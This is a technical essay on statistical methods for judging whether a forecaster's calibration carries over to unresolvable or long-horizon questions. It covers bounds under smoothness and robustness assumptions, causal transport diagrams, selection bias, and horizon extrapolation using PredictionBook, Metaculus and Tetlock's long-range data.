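Suppose the kinds lie on a line, with A and B two units apart and C one unit beyond B. If L is 20 points per unit, C's rate is between 20% and 60%, as before. If C were two units beyond B, the range would be 0–80%, and at three units C's rate could be anything. But if C were halfway between A and B, its rate would have to be exactly 60%, because A's rate would require at least 60% and B's at most 60%. The same assumption can therefore give much tighter bounds for kinds of questions that lie between those on record than for kinds that lie beyond them.

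*Monotonicity* fixes the direction of change but not its speed:

π(x) ≤ π(x′) whenever x comes before x′ in some chosen order

Sometimes logic guarantees the order of the rates, as when an event can't be less likely to happen by 2050 than by 2040. More often the order is a judgement, such as a doctor's belief that patients with higher risk scores do worse on average. If rates fall from A to B to C, then C's rate is at most 40%, and the target range is 24–44%. The lower end doesn't change, because no resolved kind lies beyond C. Adding the smoothness assumption narrows the range to 34–44%.

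*Sensitivity models* deal with hidden selection, where resolved and unresolved questions look alike but may differ in ways nobody recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) derives bounds on an algorithm's performance from limits on how far the average outcome can differ between selected and unselected cases with the same features. In a simple version,

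|P(Y = 1 | x, R = 0) − P(Y = 1 | x, R = 1)| ≤ δ

where R is 1 for resolved questions, as before, and δ is the cap.

One can also cap the ratio between the odds of an outcome in resolvable and unresolvable cases. Suppose 3% of the software patches that a guardrail lets through cause an outage. An engineer assumes that, for blocked patches with the same recorded features, the odds of an outage are within a factor of five of the odds for the patches let through. The probability of an outage for the blocked patches is then between 0.6% and 13.4%.

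Even a generous cap on the odds ratio can be wrong. Of the ten-year questions that can resolve early only as yes, all those resolved by the end of year three have the answer yes, but only 22% of those still open will, so no finite cap holds. An analyst can see this problem from the resolution rules but not from the resolved answers alone.

### Evaluating a rule that nobody has tried

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, turn the smoothness assumption into a working method. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new decision rule would perform from data collected under an old one. It usually requires overlap, so it can't evaluate a rule that takes actions the old rule never took. Their method has five steps:

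1. Separate the cases in which the old rule sometimes took the action from those in which it never did.
2. Reweight the observed outcomes to estimate what the cases with overlap contribute to the new rule's average result.
3. Fit a smooth model to the observed outcomes.
4. For each case without overlap, use the smoothness formula to find the lowest and highest average outcome that the model and L allow.
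5. Average these limits, weighted by how often the new rule would take the action, and add the contribution from the cases with overlap.

The smoothness assumption also constrains the unobserved cases relative to each other, which could have made the calculation slow. Khan and colleagues prove that these extra constraints never tighten the range, so the simple formula is enough. With enough data, the formula gives the narrowest range that the assumption permits. But with eight features, halving the mean squared error of an endpoint takes roughly 32 times as many cases, compared with twice as many for Manski's bounds.

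The method was tested on visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random from a pool. The random choices made it possible to simulate a more selective rule, under which users who seemed unlikely to click saw only the more promising articles. The test then used the method to evaluate rules that showed the full pool to more of those users, and compared the results with what happened under random selection.

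In the hardest case, 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap, and with L = 1 the range was 73.5% narrower than Manski's. In the easiest, 4.3% lacked overlap and the range was 91.5% narrower. Trusting the fitted model alone would have overestimated the click rate. With larger values of L, the ranges consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the random data. Even L = 1 is a weak restriction here, since it lets the click rate go from 0% to 100% between two users who differ as much as possible on a single feature. The ranges were narrow because most unobserved cases were close to observed ones, which may not be true of questions about the next century.

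In a second test, on yeast data, the fitted model satisfied the smoothness condition with L = 2 in every sample of 4,000 cases, but in only about 11% of samples of 10,000. With L from 3 to 5, it satisfied the condition in every sample. Data can therefore show that a chosen L is too small, but not that it is large enough, because outcomes may vary much more sharply where nobody has observed any. The values that passed also constrain outcomes only weakly. At L = 5, the condition allows any difference in outcome between two cases that differ by a fifth of the range of one feature.

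### The worst case among nearby targets

*Distributionally robust* methods place a limit on the whole target instead of on each kind of question. The analyst chooses a measure of distance D between distributions and a radius ρ, and reports the worst average loss over every target in that "ball" around the source:

worst case = largest E_Q[ℓ] over all Q with D(Q, P_S) ≤ ρ

The choice of D determines whether the ball can contain new kinds of question at all. Two common choices are

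Kullback–Leibler divergence = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P_S(x))

chi-squared divergence = Σ (Q(x) − P_S(x))² / P_S(x)

Both measures divide by the source probability, so they are infinite if the target contains C questions and the source has none. No ball of finite radius around the source contains such a target. A robust guarantee over such a ball therefore covers only new mixes of the kinds of questions already in the source.

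Total variation, the distance used earlier to bound calibration error, doesn't have this problem, and neither does the *Wasserstein distance*. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The table compares two targets with the source, which is 75% A and 25% B, using the positions on the line from the smoothness example.

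| Distance from the source | 10% A, 90% B | 10% A, 40% B, 50% C |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.95 | Infinite |
| Chi-squared | 2.25 | Infinite |
| Total variation | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Wasserstein | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Total variation is the same for both targets because it does not depend on how unfamiliar C is. Wasserstein distance does depend on this, but only through the distances the analyst assigned.

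Whether a ball admits new kinds also depends on how the divergence is defined. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that swapping source and target in the Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared formula produces balls that do admit them. It also notes that most work on total variation uses a restricted version that excludes them. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that, even without any shift, a Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample contains the true distribution with probability zero if that distribution is continuous, while a Wasserstein ball can contain it.

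The bounds are wide when the target can include new kinds of questions. For the target with 50% C, a total-variation radius of 0.65 allows any yes share from 5% to 100%. A Wasserstein radius of 1.8, with L at 20 points per unit, allows 34% to 100%. Both ranges are wider than the 34–54% found earlier, because each ball also contains many other targets at the same distance. An analyst who knows the target's mix of questions should use it to get the narrower range.

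### Robust conformal prediction

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, applied the worst-case idea to conformal prediction. Their method doesn't need density ratios. It assumes that the distribution of errors on new cases lies within a chosen radius of the distribution of past errors, and it raises the error threshold accordingly. With chi-squared divergence, a threshold that covers a share β of past errors covers at least

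β − √(ρβ(1 − β))

of the new ones. To guarantee 90% with a radius of 0.1, the threshold has to cover about 96.1% of past errors. With a radius of 2.25, it has to cover 99.6%.

They tested the method on new versions of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Other researchers had built the new versions by closely following the original procedures. Standard 95% prediction sets contained the right label for only 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images, and standard 90% sets for only 80% of the new ImageNet images. The robust sets contained the right label more often in every comparison and weren't much larger.

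The ball surrounds past errors rather than past questions, so it can include new kinds of question. The flat forecaster's error is always 0.3 or 0.7, and both occur in her record. If C questions come true 5% of the time, her errors on them have a chi-squared divergence of about 2.0 from her past errors, so a ball with a radius of 2.25 would include them. But an analyst would need to know something about C's answers to know that the radius is large enough.

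Cauchois and colleagues search the record for large groups of cases with poor coverage, then set the radius large enough to protect those groups. They reason that future data may shift at least as much as existing data vary. In the running example, this could protect against a target made up entirely of B questions, but it gives no information about C. They call the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring question they leave open.

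*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) separates two kinds of change. Every error may grow by up to ε, and a share ρ of the errors may become arbitrarily large. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the new threshold is

(1 − α + ρ) quantile of past errors + ε

In the earlier example of 99 inflation forecasts, the 90th smallest error was 1.5 percentage points. If ρ is 5% and ε is 0.5 points, the method uses the 95th smallest error and adds 0.5 points. If that error is 2 points, the interval extends 2.5 points either side of the forecast. A 90% interval becomes infinite once ρ reaches 10%. So if the target consists entirely of new kinds of question, a finite interval requires a limit on how much larger the errors can be on nearly all of them.

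*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) considers the case where errors can grow only by a limited amount. It adds a margin for sampling noise to the allowance for the shift, so it guarantees coverage for most individual records rather than only on average across records.

Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, try to avoid the very wide prediction sets that worst-case methods produce. They bound the loss of coverage using a Wasserstein distance and split its causes into covariate shift and *concept shift*, a change in how outcomes depend on features. Their training method reduces this bound. Across six datasets, it cut the gap between promised and actual coverage to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. But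 nobody can measure concept shift for questions that never resolve.

### Choosing the constant

Each of these methods needs a number (L, δ, ε or ρ) that we can't get from resolved questions. A critic could fairly say that they replace an unsupported forecast with an unsupported constant. The choice of distance is also debatable. Khan and colleagues warn that smoothness bounds become loose when there are many features, because most cases are then far apart. They add that average outcomes may differ greatly between categories, so only a large L is plausible. Kind C could easily be such a category.

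The usual reply is that people can examine a stated constant and vary it. In the example, A and B differ by 40 points and are two units apart, so L must be at least 20 points per unit. The table shows the results for higher values of L.

| L (points per unit) | Possible rate for C | Possible share for the target | Error of the 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20–60% | 34–54% | 16 to 36 points too high |
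| 30 | 10–70% | 29–59% | 11 to 41 points too high |
| 40 | 0–80% | 24–64% | 6 to 46 points too high |
| 60 | 0–100% | 24–74% | 4 points too low to 46 too high |

One can also start from the conclusion and work out what it assumes. The 70% forecast is exactly right only if C questions come true 92% of the time, 52 points more often than B questions. Anyone who carries the record over unchanged is assuming this, probably without noticing. Khan and colleagues recommend the same approach for decisions. If Yahoo wanted to adopt one of the new rules only if at least 4.5% of visitors would click, it could use the method to guarantee that rate as long as L was at most 0.5. The company could then judge from experience whether such a value was plausible.

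This seems a good answer when the conclusion holds for every constant that a reasonable person would defend. It is much weaker when the conclusion changes within that range, and researchers may then be tempted to pick whichever constant gives a usable result. Molinari quotes a 1950 warning by the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl against choosing a model just because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable.

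Whether to release the blocked patches can depend on the cap. Suppose an operator is willing to release them if the probability of an outage is below 5%. Of the patches that the guardrail let through, 3% caused an outage, so to justify releasing the blocked ones, the operator would have to assume that their odds of causing one are at most 1.7 times as high. That assumption is hard to defend if the guardrail blocked them because they looked more dangerous.

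## Causal diagrams for carrying calibration to new questions

An analyst may know something about why C questions differ from B questions, even if they can't defend a numerical limit on how much they differ. For example, the C questions may cover other topics, come with less evidence, or concern events that arise in a different way. With a causal diagram, the analyst can use this knowledge to test whether calibration carries over, without needing a constant such as L or ρ.

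### Arrows and missing arrows

A *causal diagram* shows variables as points and direct causal influences as arrows. If age affects both whether people take a drug and whether they recover, the diagram has an arrow from age to each. Every variable depends on random noise and the variables with arrows into it, but the analyst doesn't need to know the formula for that dependence. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out any direct influence, while an arrow allows an influence of any size.

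Two variables can be related only if an open path connects them. Holding b fixed blocks the paths a → b → c and a ← b → c. The path a → b ← c is already blocked, and holding b or a consequence of b fixed opens it. For example, two coin tosses are unrelated, but if a witness reports at least one tail, then a head on the first coin means a tail on the second.

### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use *selection diagrams* to compare two populations. These are causal diagrams with extra square nodes, each pointing to a variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. If no square node points to a variable, the analyst assumes its mechanism is the same in both.

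In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. A square node points to age and to nothing else. Holding age fixed then blocks every path from the square node to recovery, which gives the *transport formula*

P_NY(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P_LA(recovery | do(drug), age) × P_NY(age)

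where "do(drug)" means that everyone receives the drug, as in one arm of a trial. Pearl and Bareinboim give no figures, but suppose 60% of younger and 30% of older patients recover on the drug. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are young, 51% would recover there. If 40% are young in New York, 42% would recover there.

This is ordinary reweighting, but the diagram also shows when reweighting is wrong. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and New Yorkers score differently only because they learn the language younger. Suppose also that language skill doesn't affect recovery and that both cities have the same age mix. Then the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by language skill would introduce an error. The recorded data can look the same whether the variable is age or language skill, so researchers need causal knowledge to choose the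 right formula.

### A case where transport is impossible

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) prove in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* that some effects can't be transported. In their smallest example, a hidden variable causes both treatment and outcome, and a square node points to the outcome.

In both cities, half the people have a hidden trait, and exactly those people choose to take the drug. In Los Angeles, the symptom appears in anyone whose drug use doesn't match the trait. Nobody there has the symptom, but a trial that gave everyone the drug would cause it in half of them. In New York, everybody has the symptom. One possible explanation is that the rule is reversed there, so the symptom appears when drug use and trait match. Another is that all New Yorkers get the symptom whatever they do. Both explanations fit everything observable in New York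 and every experiment in Los Angeles. If everyone in New York took the drug, half would have the symptom under the first explanation and all of them under the second.

Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that finds a transport formula whenever the diagram permits one, and otherwise identifies the part of the diagram that prevents it. Their problem is easier than the forecaster's in one respect, because their analyst lacks only experiments in the target population and can still observe outcomes there, while nobody can observe outcomes for unresolvable questions.

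### A diagram for forecasting questions

None of these papers discusses forecasting records, so what follows is an extension of the method and not a published result. The diagram has five recorded variables and these arrows:

- Features, such as topic, point to evidence, forecast, outcome and resolution.
- Evidence, meaning how much information is available, points to the forecast.
- Hidden circumstances, which the forecaster partly learns about, point to both the forecast and the outcome.

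The diagram has no arrow from forecast to outcome because we assume that publishing the forecast doesn't change what happens. It also has no arrow from outcome to resolution, which leaves out the early-resolution problem for now. The effect of a difference between source and target depends on which variable the square node points to.

| Square node points to | Example | What the analyst must hold fixed |
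|---|---|---|
| Features | The target has more questions about AI | Features |
| Evidence | The target has fewer past cases to learn from | Features and evidence |
| Outcome | Events in the target arise in a new way | No recorded variable is enough |
| Forecast | The forecaster takes less care when nobody will keep score | No recorded variable is enough |

**If only the mix of features differs**, reweighting is justified. For example, when the flat 70% forecaster moves from 75% A to 10% A, the formula again gives 44%.

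**If the amount of evidence differs**, the reason for adjusting is less obvious, because evidence has no arrow to the outcome. But calibration compares questions with the same forecast, and the forecast is a point where arrows from evidence and from the hidden circumstances meet. Holding it fixed opens a path between them. A 70% based on ten years of data and a 70% based on a guess can therefore come true at different rates. If the analyst has recorded the amount of evidence, the correction is

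P_T(Y = 1 | f = a) = Σ P_S(Y = 1 | f = a, x, e) × P_T(x, e | f = a)

where e is the amount of evidence. The first factor comes from resolved questions, and the second requires no answers. Suppose a forecaster's 70% forecasts come true 76% of the time with ample evidence and 52% with thin evidence, and three quarters of those in her record had ample evidence. Overall they come true 70% of the time. If only a fifth of her 70% forecasts in the target have ample evidence, and features otherwise match, they will come true 0.20 × 0.76 + 0.80 × 0.52 = 57% of the time.

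**If the process that produces outcomes differs**, the square node connects directly to the outcome, and no adjustment can block that path. Calibration may still hold in the target by luck, but the record is no reason to expect it.

The question about 2126 fits two of these descriptions, depending on whether the analyst records horizon. If she does, the square node points to features, and the obstacle is the lack of overlap. If she doesn't, any effect of horizon is represented by an arrow from the square node to the outcome.

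### Predicting causes from effects

The closest published parallel is a medical paper, van Amsterdam's *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024). It compares models that predict effects from causes, such as future heart attacks from age, with models that predict causes from effects, such as a present disease from its symptoms. In his framework, a new hospital changes only the mix of causes. A perfectly calibrated model that predicts effects stays calibrated there, although its *discrimination*, how well it separates yes cases from no cases, may change. A model that predicts causes keeps its discrimination but loses its calibration. If the change also affects how causes produce effects, he concludes that nothing can be said about calibration or discrimination for either type of model.

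Questions about hidden facts are often of the second type. Suppose half of the countries that inspectors have searched held an undeclared stock of nerve agent, and that suspicious satellite images exist for 80% of countries with a stock and 20% of those without. A forecaster who says 80% whenever she sees such images is calibrated for these countries. If only 10% of uninspected countries have a stock, and the images appear at the same rates, her 80% forecasts come true 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31% of the time.

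Van Amsterdam tested his framework on 1,170 validation studies of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. Changes in discrimination varied about eight times as much for models that predicted future outcomes as for diagnostic ones, which agrees with the framework. But only 16 of the studies tested diagnostic models, and the data contained no calibration figures, so the framework's claims about calibration, which matter most here, remain untested.

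### Measuring an intermediate step

A change in how outcomes arise is less damaging if it affects only a step that someone can measure. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a drug that acts partly through a biological marker. In a new population, only the marker's response to the drug has changed. Researchers can keep the old estimates of the drug's effect at each marker level and measure the marker again in the new population.

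The same approach could work for software patches. Suppose that over five years, 10% of patches with a memory error led to a security breach, compared with 1% of the others. Memory errors occurred in 5% of patches, so the overall breach rate was about 1.5%. An AI model now writes the patches, and tests find memory errors in 30% of them. If nothing else has changed, we can estimate the new breach rate without waiting another five years. It is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 3.7%. This estimate assumes that the AI's patches don't introduce new kinds of faults, and that no hidden factor affects both memory errors and breaches.

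Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, show that causal diagrams can be used to transfer predictions, as well as treatment effects, to a new population. In one of their diagrams, an analyst can rebuild a classifier for a new population without measuring the classifier's input or the quantity it predicts in that population. Only the relationship between two other variables has changed, so she re-measures those two and takes everything else from the old data. They note that she still needs the diagram, because she can't tell from the data alone which mechanism has changed.

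### When the outcome affects resolution

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, study data that include only some cases. Their diagrams have a node for whether a case is included. For forecasts, this node represents whether the question resolves. They prove that the included cases alone determine the probability of the outcome given the features if and only if conditioning on the features blocks every path in the diagram between outcome and resolution.

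If the diagram has an arrow from outcome to resolution, we can't recover the share of yes answers among all questions from the resolved ones alone. Suppose half of all questions have the answer yes, and 90% of the yes questions but only 30% of the no questions resolve. Then 75% of the resolved questions are yes. The record would look the same if 75% of all questions were yes and the answer had no effect on resolution. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any two unequal resolution rates, and more data of the same kind would not help.

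The ten-year questions that can resolve early only as yes are an extreme case. Scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed removes the arrow, because the deadline then determines which questions are scored. Survival analysis keeps the arrow but adds an assumption about timing. Economists make similar trade-offs. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) finds that selection bias in a model of women's labour supply can't be corrected without stronger assumptions about the form of the relationships.

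Some comparisons stay correct even with the arrow in place. If resolution depends only on the answer, the odds ratio between two kinds of question is the same among resolved questions as among all questions. With the resolution rates above, the share of yes answers among resolved questions would be 92% for kind A instead of 80%, and 67% for kind B instead of 40%. Both shares are too high, but the odds for A are six times those for B in either case. An audit of a random sample could then supply the overall share of yes answers, which Bareinboim and colleagues show is enough to recover the correct rate for each kind.

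Their other remedy requires a variable that separates outcome from resolution. Suppose a question's answer affects whether it resolves only through press coverage. The answer is yes for 30% of all questions. The press covers 80% of the yes cases and 20% of the no cases, and 90% of covered questions resolve, compared with 10% of the rest. The resolved questions are then 55% yes. But within each coverage group, the resolved questions are representative, with a yes share of 63% among covered questions and about 10% among uncovered ones. Coverage can be counted for open questions too, and 38% of all questions have it, so the corrected share is 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 30%. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) reviews results that rely on extra measurements of this kind, which it calls privileged information. This correction can't yet be applied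 to questions about events due in 2126, because there is no coverage of those events to count.

### Can anyone justify the diagram?

A causal diagram can show that evidence needs to be recorded and language skill doesn't, which saves work and prevents mistakes. But it can't show whether the record contains any questions with as little evidence as the target question. Van Amsterdam's theorem for calibration explicitly assumes overlap between the recorded cases and the target cases. The transport formula requires it too, because a recovery rate for older patients has to be estimated from older patients.

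The missing arrows are harder to defend. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, object that methods of this type require outcomes to have the same distribution in both populations once the recorded variables are fixed, which they consider a much stronger assumption than clinical scientists have traditionally thought necessary. One alternative is to assume only that a treatment multiplies risk by the same factor in both populations. For example, codeine might raise the risk of side effects by the same factor in Norwegians and Japanese who share a variant of a gene involved in drug metabolism, even if their risks without codeine differ. But turning that factor into a probability requires knowing the untreated risk in the target population. For unresolvable questions, the equivalent would be a base rate that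 nobody has observed.

The statistician Andrew Gelman instead favours hierarchical models, which typically treat the rates in different populations as draws from a common distribution. In *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings* (2012), he continues an exchange with Bareinboim, who asked what guarantees the method provides and how it would solve even a toy problem. For kind C, we can't use the record to test the assumption of a common distribution, just as we can't use it to test a missing arrow.

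Pearl and Bareinboim concede that selection diagrams require more knowledge than ordinary causal diagrams. But they argue that any attempt to justify carrying findings across populations requires such knowledge, and that a diagram at least exposes it to criticism. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Their argument is a good defence of drawing a diagram, but it gives no reason to believe that a particular diagram is correct.

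Some of the missing knowledge might come from data. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that causal discovery algorithms could help when nobody knows the diagram, and *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian way to find suitable adjustment variables without a diagram.

Comparing groups of resolved questions can also provide indirect evidence that an arrow is missing. Van Amsterdam argues that calibration that holds while discrimination changes is better evidence of robustness than when neither changes, because then the groups may hardly differ. Steady calibration from one-month to one-year questions is therefore better evidence for ignoring horizon, within that range, if the forecaster is also worse at distinguishing questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no at a year than at a month.

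## Extrapolating from short to long forecast horizons

If a forecaster's calibration changes between one month and one year, an analyst can measure the change at horizons where answers exist and extrapolate it to horizons where they don't. For the question about 2126, she would have to extrapolate from a few years of data to a century, and calibration is hard to measure properly even over those few years.

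### Building a curve by horizon

The analyst sorts resolved forecasts into bands by h, the time left when the forecaster made them. In each band she calculates the Brier score and, for each forecast a, the calibration gap:

calibration gap at a and h = a − P(Y = 1 | f = a, horizon h)

Accuracy and calibration can change independently. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 90% or 10% a month ahead and 60% or 40% ten years ahead, and her calibration gap is zero at both horizons. Her Brier score still rises from 0.09 to 0.24.

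Analysts can compare forecasts at different horizons in two ways. They can ask forecasters the same question repeatedly, such as who will win an election, two years, one year and one month before the vote. This holds the question fixed, but it can't test horizons longer than the time between when the question is first asked and when it resolves. Analysts can also compare different questions, some due in a month and others in ten years. This is closer to what someone relying on a century-long forecast needs, but the questions also differ in topic and difficulty.

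Comparing horizons within each question can give the opposite result from comparing them across different questions. Suppose forecasts of a share price score 0.25 a week ahead and 0.20 a day ahead, while forecasts of a country's population score 0.06 three years ahead and 0.02 one year ahead, where lower is better. Scores for each question worsen at the longer horizon, yet the forecasts made years ahead score far better than those made days ahead. Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

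Something like this seems to have happened in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* (niplav, 2022), which compared forecasts from Metaculus and PredictionBook, an older and less formal site where hobbyists record predictions. The table gives the direction of the effect and, where available, the correlation between distance and Brier score. A positive correlation means error grows with distance.

| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
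|---|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled | Slightly worse with distance (0.02) | Slightly better with distance (−0.02) |
| One average per question | No clear relation (−0.01) | Slightly better for longer questions (−0.05) |
| Forecasts on the same question | Worse with distance | Worse with distance |

Only PredictionBook shows the full reversal, and the correlation across its questions is tiny. Its same-question result also appeared only after niplav dropped questions with fewer than ten predictions. But Nuño Sempere got a similar result by subtracting each question's average score from the scores of its forecasts. After this adjustment, forecasts made further ahead did worse on both sites, though the effect was again very small.

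There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. Its roughly 48,000 Metaculus data points are snapshots of the community forecast on only 557 questions, so they contain much less information than 48,000 separate forecasts would. After Sempere found a fatal flaw in an earlier version, niplav rewrote nearly all of the study, and warns that mistakes may remain.

### Dillon's PredictionBook data

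Dillon collected 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by 1,846 people on 14,033 questions. The table shows the average Brier score in each band and the average score the same forecasts would have earned if perfectly calibrated.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if calibrated | 70% forecast after Dillon's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 64% |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 53% |
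| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 54% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 49% |

Dillon's calibration plots show that events happened less often than people forecast, and that this bias was larger at long horizons. The Brier scores alone might suggest that calibration doesn't change with horizon, because the gap between the actual and the calibrated score stays close to 0.02 in every band. The longest forecasts also have the best Brier scores.

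The average scores hide the bias because its effects can cancel. Suppose forecasts are always ten points too high, so that 20% forecasts come true 10% of the time and 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time. If the forecasts were calibrated, each group would score 0.16. Instead, the 20% forecasts score 0.10, because the unlikely events happened even less often than forecast, and the 80% forecasts score 0.22, because the likely events also happened less often than forecast. If the two groups are the same size, the average is still exactly 0.16.

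The last column of the table comes from straight lines that Dillon fitted to half of the PredictionBook forecasts made by people with at least 25 forecasts each. For horizons over five years, the line is

corrected forecast = 0.8587 × f − 0.1089

When Dillon applied the lines to the other half of the data, only the forecasts with horizons under a year came out well calibrated. The line above also turns a 10% forecast into a negative probability. He treats the lines as a rough guide to the direction of the error. Most of the change comes between the first band and the second, so the lines don't suggest a steady drift that one could extend to fifty years.

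Dillon suspects that people neglect base rates. Most PredictionBook questions ask whether something will happen, and forecasters may be reluctant to give a very low probability to a plausible event that has years left to occur. Metaculus's community forecast showed a similar pattern on 798 questions, with probabilities that were well calibrated at horizons under a year and increasingly too high beyond that. On Metaculus, however, the Brier score got worse as the horizon lengthened, from 0.151 under a year to 0.169 in the longest band.

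Some of the bias may come from Dillon measuring horizon as the time from the forecast to the question's actual resolution. In the earlier example of 1,000 ten-year questions with correct 30% forecasts, once all the questions have resolved, 163 of the 300 events have happened in the first five years, so their forecasts count as having horizons under five years. The band for longer horizons contains the other 137 events and all 700 questions that resolve no. Only 16% of the forecasts in that band come true, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster appears to overestimate probabilities by 14 percentage points. Measuring horizon to the scheduled deadline would avoid this.

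The 1,369 longest forecasts are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because a single shock can affect many of them. Dillon expects, for example, that the pandemic affected many forecasts made in 2015 on a range of topics.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

The longest forecasts to be scored systematically come from Tetlock's earlier study of experts. Most of these were still open when he published in 2005. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the 25-year forecasts had come due by 2022. Thirteen people had forecast in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each gave probabilities on the same subjects for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, which makes it easier to separate the effect of horizon from that of topic than in the PredictionBook data.

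One set of questions asked whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. In each year, the researchers chose 21 entities that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one or could plausibly start one, and left out implausible candidates such as Iceland. The other set, asked only in 1997, covered 40 possible secessions and border changes. The table gives Brier scores. The base-rate forecaster assigns every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions at that horizon whose answer turned out to be yes, which nobody could have known in advance.

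| Horizon | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Over all horizons, experts on nuclear proliferation had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. Experts on borders had no advantage, at 0.097 against 0.092. Error grew by 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 a year on proliferation, although both rates are heavily rounded. The base-rate forecaster's error grew by about 0.08 in both fields between 5 and 25 years, so a faster rise in uncertainty doesn't explain why the forecasters' error grew faster on borders. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the base-rate forecaster's at ten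 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

The proliferation experts' advantage came almost entirely from distinguishing likely proliferators from unlikely ones. Miscalibration contributed only 0.002 to their score and 0.003 to the other forecasters', and on borders it contributed 0.002 for both groups. These small figures are some evidence that calibration lasts, but they pool the three horizons. At 25 years, forecasts of proliferation were about six points too high on average and forecasts of border change about three points too low, so a correction learned from either topic would have made forecasts on the other worse. The proliferation result fits the pattern in Dillon's data, where distant events happened less often than people expected, but the border result is the opposite.

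Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters some chance of success, and the period turned out to be fairly calm. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. They answered zero 65% of the time, and only three countries changed nuclear status.

### Extending a fitted curve

To go beyond 25 years, Tetlock and colleagues fit a curve of the form

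Brier score at t = 1 / (1 + (t / α)^(−β))

which starts at 0 and can rise as high as 1. The fitted values of α and β set how fast it rises. On this projection, the proliferation experts would still beat a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, after a hundred years. On borders, both groups would fall to that level just after fifty. But 0.25 is an easy standard for rare events. Someone who ruled out every new nuclear power for 25 years would have scored 0.12.

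The extrapolation depends heavily on the form of the curve. niplav fitted two other curves to the pooled forecasts to estimate when forecasts become almost useless, which he defined as a Brier score of 0.24. Both curves level off at 0.25, but one starts at 0.125 and the other at 0.

| Data | Curve starting at 0.125 | Curve starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 3.6 years | 75 days |
| PredictionBook | 18 years | Under a day |

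The curves fit almost equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.031 and 0.035 in predicting individual scores on Metaculus. Yet their estimates differ by a factor of about 18 on Metaculus, and by far more on PredictionBook. The estimate of under a day can't be right, since Dillon's PredictionBook forecasts over five years scored 0.140. The 18-year estimate may also be wrong, because no forecast in the data reached much beyond ten years.

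An invented record shows the same problem for calibration. Suppose a forecaster's 70% forecasts become too high by about one point for each year of horizon, and her record covers five years. One analyst extends a straight line. Another expects the bias to level off and uses

gap = 15 × (1 − (2/3)^(h/5))

| Horizon | Share that comes true, straight line | Share that comes true, levelling off |
|---|---|---|
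| 1 year | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 3 years | 67.0% | 66.8% |
| 5 years | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 10 years | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| 25 years | 45.0% | 57.0% |
| 50 years | 20.0% | 55.3% |

The curves differ by at most about a quarter of a point during the first five years. Even with 33,600 resolved questions at one horizon, sampling noise would be as large as that difference. At fifty years, the curves are 35 points apart. Assuming a limit on how fast the true frequency can change would give a range instead of a single curve, but the analyst would still have to choose the limit.

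### Compounding a yearly risk

For events that could happen in any year, a forecaster can extrapolate the risk itself. If the risk is f in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A risk of 1% a year compounds to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly risks would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%.

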